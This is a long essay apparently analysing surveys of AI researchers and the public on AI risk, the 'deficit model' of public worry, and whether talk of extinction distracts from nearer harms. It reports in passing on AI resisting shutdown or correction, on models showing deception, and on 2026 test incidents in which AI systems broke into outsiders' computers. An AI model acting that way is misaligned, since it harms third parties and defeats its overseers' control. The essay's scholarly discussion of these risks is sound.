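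That overlap affects how to read the study's most quotable result, that 77% of respondents (78% in the paper's abstract) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny could still agree, because they might want some colleagues to monitor the risk, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. The result shows that most respondents considered the subject legitimate. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

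### Unfamiliarity or prior belief?

Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. The argument that an AI might resist its operators without malice depends heavily on this idea, but only 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For the "AI alignment problem", the best-known safety term, the figures were 47% and 33%.

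The respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Field asked whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who did, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. If unfamiliarity explains the difference, many researchers are unworried about a danger without having considered the main arguments for it, so neither their 5% estimates nor their silence should reassure anyone.

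But the same results would appear if researchers' beliefs led them to learn the terms. Researchers who already suspect that humans will lose control of AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than those who think AGI is a fantasy. The link UCL found between believing in AGI and naming existential risk fits this explanation. So does Field's sample, in which the safety researchers, who chose the subject as their career, knew the terms best and were by far the most worried. This small group could account for part of the correlation.

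The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and at −0.30 with the belief that people can always switch AI off. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% and 9% of the variation in those answers. Familiarity with any of the safety terms was almost uncorrelated with agreeing that researchers should be concerned (−0.06 to 0.09). Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly" correlates with lower concern overstates these results.

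Researchers may also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data, although people in machine learning do this routinely. Similarly, a researcher could have thought about whether an AI would resist being switched off without ever hearing the phrase "instrumental convergence".

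Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts discussed dangers from advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts on danger had much the same effect as the magazine article.

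If ignorance were the main reason for calm, reading the arguments should have had more effect. But the test was weak, because only 87 people reached the last part, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading doesn't teach someone a field. AI Impacts' much larger sample gives better evidence. If unfamiliarity kept estimates down, people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given much lower probabilities than everyone else, but their median was the same.

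Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains a small part of researchers' calm about extinction risk, and their prior beliefs about whether AGI is possible probably explain more. Testing this properly would mean following the same researchers for years to see whether they became worried before or after learning the arguments.

Field suggests another reason why informed people disagree, drawn from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Some researchers think like engineers and start from existing systems and their current problems, while others think like philosophers and ask what would happen with systems far beyond today's. An engineer can understand the argument that AI could cause human extinction and still discount it because nobody has observed the kind of system it describes. One of Field's respondents criticized a text for its naive extrapolation from a graph, saying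 that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows not to do that.

### What researchers have told surveys since the summer of 2026

The engineers' position depends on what existing systems do, and that has changed. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. No large survey of AI researchers appears to have taken place since those incidents. AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier.

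Two small polls are more recent. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible.

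Nearly two-thirds of respondents found a major risk to humanity plausible within five years, which is hard to call distant speculation, although "plausible" is a low bar and a major risk does not necessarily mean extinction. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's report that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping it may describe the same poll, with those who wanted a complete stop added.

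The Cybernews respondents otherwise answered much like UCL's did two years earlier. Most thought the main dangers came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society, and 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the poll cannot show whether opinion has shifted by a few points since 2024.

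The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question similar to AI Impacts', about the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control, before 2050. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary on the Swedish news site Omni, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak.

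A third group told the newspaper that too little is known to give any estimate. Almost all of AI Impacts' respondents answer its extinction questions, so its medians probably include numbers from people who would have said too little is known if the questionnaire had offered that option.

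## How do researchers explain the public's worry?

Many AI researchers think the public worries about AI partly because it does not understand the technology. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on its 2024 survey, concluded that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. Social scientists use this term for the assumption that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it. Someone who assumes this will probably respond to public worry by explaining the technology better rather than by changing it.

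### Too much worry and too little understanding

O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI. The type of employer made no significant difference to whether researchers agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, or that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

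Company researchers have an interest in keeping the public calm, since alarm can lead to regulation. But they also criticise their own industry, and were more likely than other researchers to name hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, as their greatest worry (7% against 4%).

The deficit model holds that people worry too much about AI because they know too little about it. A researcher can agree that people know too little without thinking that they worry too much. James Koppel, who signed the 2023 pause letter and worries most about existential risk, told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* that he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". He could agree that most people don't understand the risks and conclude that they should be more afraid. UCL also found that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits,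 which suggests that they don't only want to reassure the public.

When UCL's respondents named their greatest worries, 5.4% cited the public's poor understanding of AI and 5.1% cited hype. One complained that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another objected to people who overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and thought they should know roughly how it works, as they should with a washing machine. A smaller group (1.6%) doubted that even experts understand AI.

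Of the AI researchers UCL surveyed, 77% chose misinformation as a possible harm of AI, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The British public chose the same three most often, so researchers who think the public worries too much are unlikely to mean that it worries about the wrong things.

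### Hype and the fear of losing a job

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has published the most detailed version of the argument that hype misleads the public. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers chaired by Francesca Rossi of IBM wrote AAAI's report on the future of the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025, drawing on a survey of 475 researchers. Academics made up 67% of respondents and company staff 19%, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

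The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that earlier waves of hype mostly stayed within academic conferences and scientific magazines, whereas the current one has reached the mainstream press and social media. Generative AI is the first AI that most people have knowingly encountered, so they have no way to judge the claims about it. The word "AI" makes this worse because it covers so many different systems. The chapter borrows Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, so almost any claim about vehicles would be true of only a few of them.

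According to the chapter, people who believe the hype come to fear that AI will soon take their jobs. It gives the example of truck driving, where predictions about self-driving trucks led social scientists to study new occupations for displaced drivers. Those predictions turned out to be wildly optimistic.

The example does not fit the polls well. In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers, so if hype about driverless trucks misled anyone, it misled the experts more. Most Americans also don't seem to overrate AI. In 2026, Gallup found that they still thought AI did worse than people on every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 polls, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Yet most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some may rate today's systems poorly but believe predictions about the next ten years, and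 others may expect employers to accept worse work if it is cheaper.

The timing also fits poorly with the hype explanation. The chapter cites an estimate by the business research company Gartner that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak in November 2024. If that is right, and if hype was the main cause of the fear, the fear should have eased afterwards, but it grew in Gallup's polls. However, Gartner's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and hype may have grown again since.

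Most respondents to AAAI's survey share the chapter's general complaint, with 79% disagreeing that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. 90% said that the mismatch was hindering AI research, mostly because hype was steering its direction, and 87% wanted researchers to organise an effort to educate the public, the press and investors. Smaller majorities supported fact-checking claims about AI (78%) and holding recorded public debates (74%). The chapter gives 59% support for a public record of predictions that researchers would check regularly, but its breakdown of that answer adds up to 69%.

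These figures come from the 36% of respondents who chose to answer questions on this theme, or about 170 people. The chapter acknowledges that researchers annoyed by hype had more reason to choose it. The question about hindrance also presumed that the mismatch was hindering research and asked only in what way. The survey did not ask whose perception was wrong, so a researcher who disagreed that perception matches reality could have been thinking of investors, or of people who underestimate AI.

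### Films, newspapers and company leaders

Science fiction is the oldest explanation researchers have proposed for the public's worry about AI. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a study of 134 highly rated science-fiction films, in which 74 of the 108 robots had a humanoid shape and 68 of those could interact with people almost at a human level. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that only 19% of respondents to a 2016 CBS News survey had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*, and that 58% in another poll said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

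Communications of the ACM describes a study by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, which found that people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as something that takes jobs or watches people. This is better evidence that films shape opinion than the fact that people have seen them. Films may therefore explain part of the fear of extinction, but they explain the more common fear of job loss poorly.

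*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that fiction also influences the researchers who complain about it, by affecting how they imagine the technology they are building. Its example is the paper on the game-playing system AlphaZero, whose developers called it "superhuman" and said that it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. Sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2022) interviewed AI specialists for a doctoral thesis to find out how imagined futures influence practical decisions, including which experts to believe.

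Researchers also often blame journalists. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions* reports complaints that findings become distorted once they leave the laboratory, and adds that reporters may lack the background to describe AI accurately even when researchers explain it well. Interviews suggest researchers remember the alarming stories best. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a pilot study, reports interviews with researchers who use AI to study public health. They regarded AI as one unexciting research tool among several, and thought the public saw it either as a miracle or as an imminent danger. An analysis of news articles about AI in health, done for the same study, found a few dystopian stories, but far fewer than the interviewees had implied. Most of the coverage was optimistic and presented AI as new and certain to work.

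Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found in 2017 that 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about loss of control and about work were growing. AAAI's chapter cites this study. Coverage became more negative after ChatGPT's release, especially in regional media, according to research cited in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). So the press may have added to public worry since late 2022, but it can't be the source of all of it. Alarming headlines also don't easily set people's priorities. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in three experiments with 10,800 participants that people remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

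Other researchers point to what company leaders say. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, discussed the King's survey in her conference slides *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026). She put the comment "No wonder really that people are worried" just before the results on Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Most of the public thought the forecast likely, as did 63% of university students and 59% of employers, who are better placed than most to know whether they will hire fewer beginners.

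Believing the forecast did not make the students hostile to AI. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 47% of them thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the general public. They may simply have trusted what a chief executive said about jobs. Blaming company leaders for public worry is therefore different from blaming public ignorance, because people who believe Amodei are relying on someone who knows the technology well, even if his forecast is wrong.

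### Researchers who blame other researchers

Some researchers think their own colleagues have frightened the public. Ananya Karanam of UCL, writing for Responsible AI UK, contrasts the survey's replies with "attention-grabbing extinction narratives" and with prominent people who give probabilities of doom. She accepts that many of those giving these warnings also build the systems. The complaint is at least a decade old, and for most of that time it has been about who counts as an expert and what their surveys show.

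In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology executives Elon Musk and Bill Gates warned that AI could become a danger to humanity. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) replied that none of them was an AI researcher. It quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said that the popular dystopian vision was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", whereas a system could be very capable without having aims of its own.

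Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz, a former president, took a middle position that year in the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine. They thought computer scientists should study how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk seemed small and remote, but they urged more work on nearer dangers such as software errors and cyberattacks. Scientific American reports that Dietterich later declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because he thought its questions took a "doomer" perspective. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, lists a series of videos on AAAI's report, including one from January 2026 in which Dietterich and Brooks discuss perception and reality.

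Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a poll in 2016. He objected to the influence of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the surveys of researchers that Bostrom cited. So he asked 193 AAAI fellows, senior members elected for their contributions to the field, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied (41%), and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results.

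| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale University, and Stuart Russell answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no danger. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The poll could equally have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

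Bostrom asked about harm, and more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is weaker evidence about extinction than it sounds, because an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still held that claims about AI risk need data, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their quarrel suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. Dafoe and Russell claimed only that preparation should start early, not that superintelligence was near.

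Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about what the poll showed, and later forecasts have weakened the case for Etzioni's 25-year cutoff. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task. That is not exactly what Etzioni asked about, but the date was beyond his cutoff in 2016 and only 18 years away when the respondents gave it.

People who warn about AI also criticise media coverage of it. Most of the pause-letter signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* saw a large gap between reality and the mainstream understanding of AI. In the paper's admittedly caricatured account, the public imagines AI as a vaguely terrifying destroyer because the media sensationalise it. One signatory, Chuck Anderson, said this sensationalism had led people to misunderstand what AI could do and to neglect its potential harm. Alarmed and unalarmed researchers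 therefore agree that the public misunderstands AI, but disagree about how people would feel if they understood it correctly.

### Does knowing more make people worry less?

The deficit model predicts that people who know more about AI will worry less about it, and that worry will fall as knowledge spreads. Britain's long-running survey of attitudes to science usually finds that people who feel more informed about a technology tend to be more positive about it. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* reports that AI is an exception. Many adults feel fairly well informed about it, yet 36% think its risks outweigh its benefits and 33% think the reverse.

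YouGov's polls are stronger evidence against the model. Americans who claimed to know a great deal about AI were more likely than others to fear extinction, though their age may be part of the reason. Some evidence supports the model, however. The review by Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though they can be more concerned about particular risks.

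Trends over time do not support the model either. Gallup found that the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026. Among 18- to 29-year-olds it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024, although they had also become more familiar with AI. Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* reports that a King's College London poll of 2,055 adults in Britain found that the share who saw more risks than benefits had risen between 2023 and 2026, and that experience with AI did not make people more comfortable with it.

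Defenders of the deficit model could make two replies. The first is that attitudes did improve for two years as people got used to the technology, with Gallup's figure for harm falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. That is true, but it means that something other than familiarity caused the later reversal. The second, stronger reply is that all these surveys measure how informed people *feel*, and someone who has read many exaggerated headlines may feel very well informed. To answer it, a survey would have to test people's knowledge of AI and compare the scores with their worries.

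Teaching people how AI works may also fail to calm them, because the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey suggests that their views do not depend on technical detail. Roshni Modhvadia told Communications of the ACM that Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing. She linked this to the disproportionate effect of such tools on minority ethnic communities, which people can worry about without knowing how the technology works. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, also notes in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that people are more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards such as human oversight. It found that even people with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about what it will do to society.

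Researchers may overlook this kind of knowledge because of how they think about AI. Emma Dahlin (2021), a social scientist, argues that AI research tends to treat a system first as a technical object, which has social consequences only once someone uses it. This view can make computer scientists seem best placed to understand the risks, even though many of the risks that worry both groups most, such as disinformation and cybercrime, depend at least as much on how people behave as on how the system works.

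Some politicians make the same assumption as researchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology minister, as saying that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". He concluded that the government had to inspire confidence.

Field applied something like the deficit model to researchers, and a lack of knowledge probably explains only a small part of their attitudes too.

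### What the public does get wrong

Researchers are right that many people have a hazy idea of AI. In *'Scary Robots'*, a British survey from before ChatGPT, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, members of the public were more inclined than experts to think that AI would be conscious or know everything within ten years. Participants in focus groups on military AI, described in Communications of the ACM, relied heavily on conspiracy theories and misinformation from social media. Some fears of AI taking over probably rest on mistakes like these.

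The public may also underrate AI, since it usually expected less progress than the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did. Few people in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. People can't worry about uses they don't know about, so better information might make the public more worried.

It is also not always clear which view is correct. The UCL respondent who wanted people to recognise that AI is only statistics answered the same survey in which half of the researchers called AGI inevitable. Anyone running public education on the scale that AAAI's respondents want would have to choose between those views or teach people that researchers disagree.

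## Do researchers think talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms?

Some AI researchers think that warnings about human extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Others think governments will not prepare in time unless researchers talk about the risk. The published results of the large researcher surveys do not show how many hold each opinion. Only 3.4% of respondents to UCL's survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, but someone who worries most about misinformation may still want colleagues to warn about extinction.

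Researchers who argue about this in public disagree about how real the risk of extinction is and what effects talking about it has. Some critics would object to such talk even if the risk were above zero, because they think it leads to bad decisions now.

### Hinton and Bengio: prevention takes time

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the 2018 Turing Award, signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They and other researchers explained their reasoning more fully that year in *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress*.

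They argue that companies are trying to build AI systems that act on their own, though nobody knows how to make sure such systems will pursue the goals people intend. A system more capable than its operators might resist correction. "Without sufficient caution, we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems," they write. If the loss is irreversible, responding after it happens would be too late. They also point out that governments took decades to respond seriously to climate change, and warn that decades may be too long for AI.

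Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues do not treat extinction and nearer harms as competing concerns. They expect cybercrime and social manipulation to escalate rapidly if people lose control of AI, and they ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The argument's weakness is that it could justify early preparation for almost any irreversible disaster, so it depends on how likely this one is. In summer 2026, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The break-ins show that AI can already do damage its developers did not intend, which makes one step of the argument more plausible, though they fall far short of taking permanent control of the future.

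### Gebru, Bender and Mitchell: the companies benefit

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender said that the March 2023 pause letter stoked fear of imaginary digital minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Gebru and Mitchell once led Google's AI ethics team, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They were among the four co-authors of a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

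They argue that warnings about a future machine escaping control focus the public on the machine, whereas the harms they list come from decisions by people and companies that regulators could hold responsible today. They also argue that warning that a product might end the world implies it is extraordinarily powerful, which helps the company selling it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 article by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as an example of the view that extinction talk diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

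The Wire Science, an Indian science site, published a similar argument, asking why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". It suggested that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than dealing with the harms their systems already cause. Others extend the argument to poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy groups in the global North present extinction as the most important risk, they attract more investment to the digital economy while ignoring people who are suffering now.

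A company might welcome talk of extinction for this reason, but that does not make the warnings false. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and many signatories of the 2023 letters were academics. Companies can also benefit from a focus on present harms. In her account for Responsible AI UK, Ananya Karanam notes that researchers' concern with how people use AI fits recent calls from technology enthusiasts to regulate the use of AI but not its development.

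### Narayanan and Kapoor: bad policy from a speculative risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case against organising policy around extinction in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They later wrote in their newsletter, which they renamed after the essay, that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done.

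Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The same was true of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no observation today can settle what governments will do.

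They think it may be zero because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. A clever system might behave well in tests and badly later, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But they regard this as an engineering problem, partly because developers can look inside a system and use other AI to detect deception.

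If AI is a normal technology, the larger dangers come from people and organisations using it for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor include among these entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They object to the extinction framing mainly because measures against a rogue superintelligence can make these dangers worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might make it easier to control, but it would also concentrate wealth and power. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

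They also reject using extinction probabilities to weigh costs and benefits. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so they regard the estimates as personal judgments. On this view, the medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' surveys should not guide policy, however well the survey team chose its respondents. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

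The asteroid example also supports talking about extinction risk. Astronomers reported a 2% chance of impact even though it might turn out to be zero, and they took more measurements. If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to study it while continuing to talk about it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they want more research on risks and closer monitoring of AI failures.

Their critics dispute the premises. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues against six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning its goals with theirs. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later critique on the forum LessWrong, makes many of the same points with newer evidence. Its author suspects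 that the original essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to a critic who accepts their view on jobs but not on safety. They conceded that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders online, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They were writing about attackers who misuse AI, but a few weeks later AI companies began to disclose break-ins that their own systems had carried out without a criminal directing them.

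Those incidents are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that tests in less important settings should catch dangerous behaviour before it matters, because outsiders suffered break-ins during the tests themselves. The incidents are less of a problem for their proposed remedy, which is to put most defences in the systems that AI might attack, because a well-protected computer is harder to break into whether the intruder is a person or a program.

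### LeCun: the risk itself is a mistake

Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. He argues that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans and some other animals compete for status because evolution gave them that drive, and he thinks an AI would not acquire it just by becoming more intelligent. He expects engineers to choose its goals and improve its safeguards over time, much as they made jet engines reliable through years of refinement. In 2024 he said that before worrying about controlling machines much smarter than people, researchers would need at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat.

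LeCun can object to talk of extinction even if it doesn't distract people from other harms, because if the risk is close to zero, any time spent on it is wasted. He has also accused the heads of leading AI companies of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt competitors and open research. He made this accusation while working for Meta, which released its models openly and would have suffered from such rules.

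LeCun's point about dominance addresses a weaker argument than the one safety researchers make. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. This argument doesn't assume that AI will want power for its own sake. The real disagreement is over whether engineers can reliably prevent AI from pursuing such subgoals, and his comparison with jet engines holds only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

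### What the distraction claim requires

The claim that talk of extinction harms efforts on present problems is true only if people or institutions have limited attention for AI, talk of extinction takes up a larger share of it, and present harms get less concern as a result.

Many experts find this plausible. People interviewed for the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* generally disliked the AI stories that dominate popular culture. The study concluded that narratives about superintelligence and existential risk are important but may distract from pressing issues. One interviewee said that thought experiments about artificial general intelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

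A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in reply why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that when someone claims one worry about AI distracts from another, people should generally assume the claim is false.

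YouGov's April 2023 poll gives the essay some support, because some respondents were concerned about every cause of extinction the poll listed. People can worry about one danger without worrying less about another. But newspapers' front-page space and parliamentary committees' time are limited, so talk of extinction is more likely to draw attention away from nearer harms in institutions than in individuals.

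### What extinction headlines did to readers

Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on individuals in the three experiments with 10,800 participants mentioned earlier. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

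Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

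In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each of several problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They used all three ratings in the third experiment.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the group that read nothing. "Could be chance" means the change was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

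| Outcome rated | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

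The extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In February the headlines made immediate harms seem slightly more plausible. Perhaps reading about one danger makes people more suspicious of the technology in general.

The May result of −0.42 is the only one that fits the distraction claim. The June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and asked participants to rate every statement instead of one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Its reported results imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale is unlikely. But only the May experiment had British participants. Its result may have been due to chance, or the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently.

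Hoes does not appear to have wanted this result. The LessWrong essay criticises her for calling the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but adds that any bias this reveals would have made her result less likely.

Participants rated each outcome separately, so they could rate both extinction and bias highly without choosing between them. The distraction claim is about such choices. A stronger test would ask people to divide a fixed sum among AI problems after reading the headlines, and see whether they gave less to present harms. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines shortly after people read them, so they cannot show the effects of years of such coverage.

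Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or". Hoes described the study's findings more cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

### News, research money and lawmakers' time

Critics such as Gebru and Bender are concerned mainly with what companies, funders and governments do, which a survey of readers cannot test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance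 agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

Alarmist coverage of AI often draws on existential themes, according to research that Hoes and Gilardi cite. This supports the claim that talk of extinction gets news coverage, but not the claim that it reduces coverage of nearer harms. To support the second claim, someone would have to show that stories about present harms became rarer as extinction stories multiplied. Any such decline could also affect later research. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms, relies on news reports, so harms that journalists overlook may never enter it.

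The best count of published work is in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by faulty or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as an AI tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. This group includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

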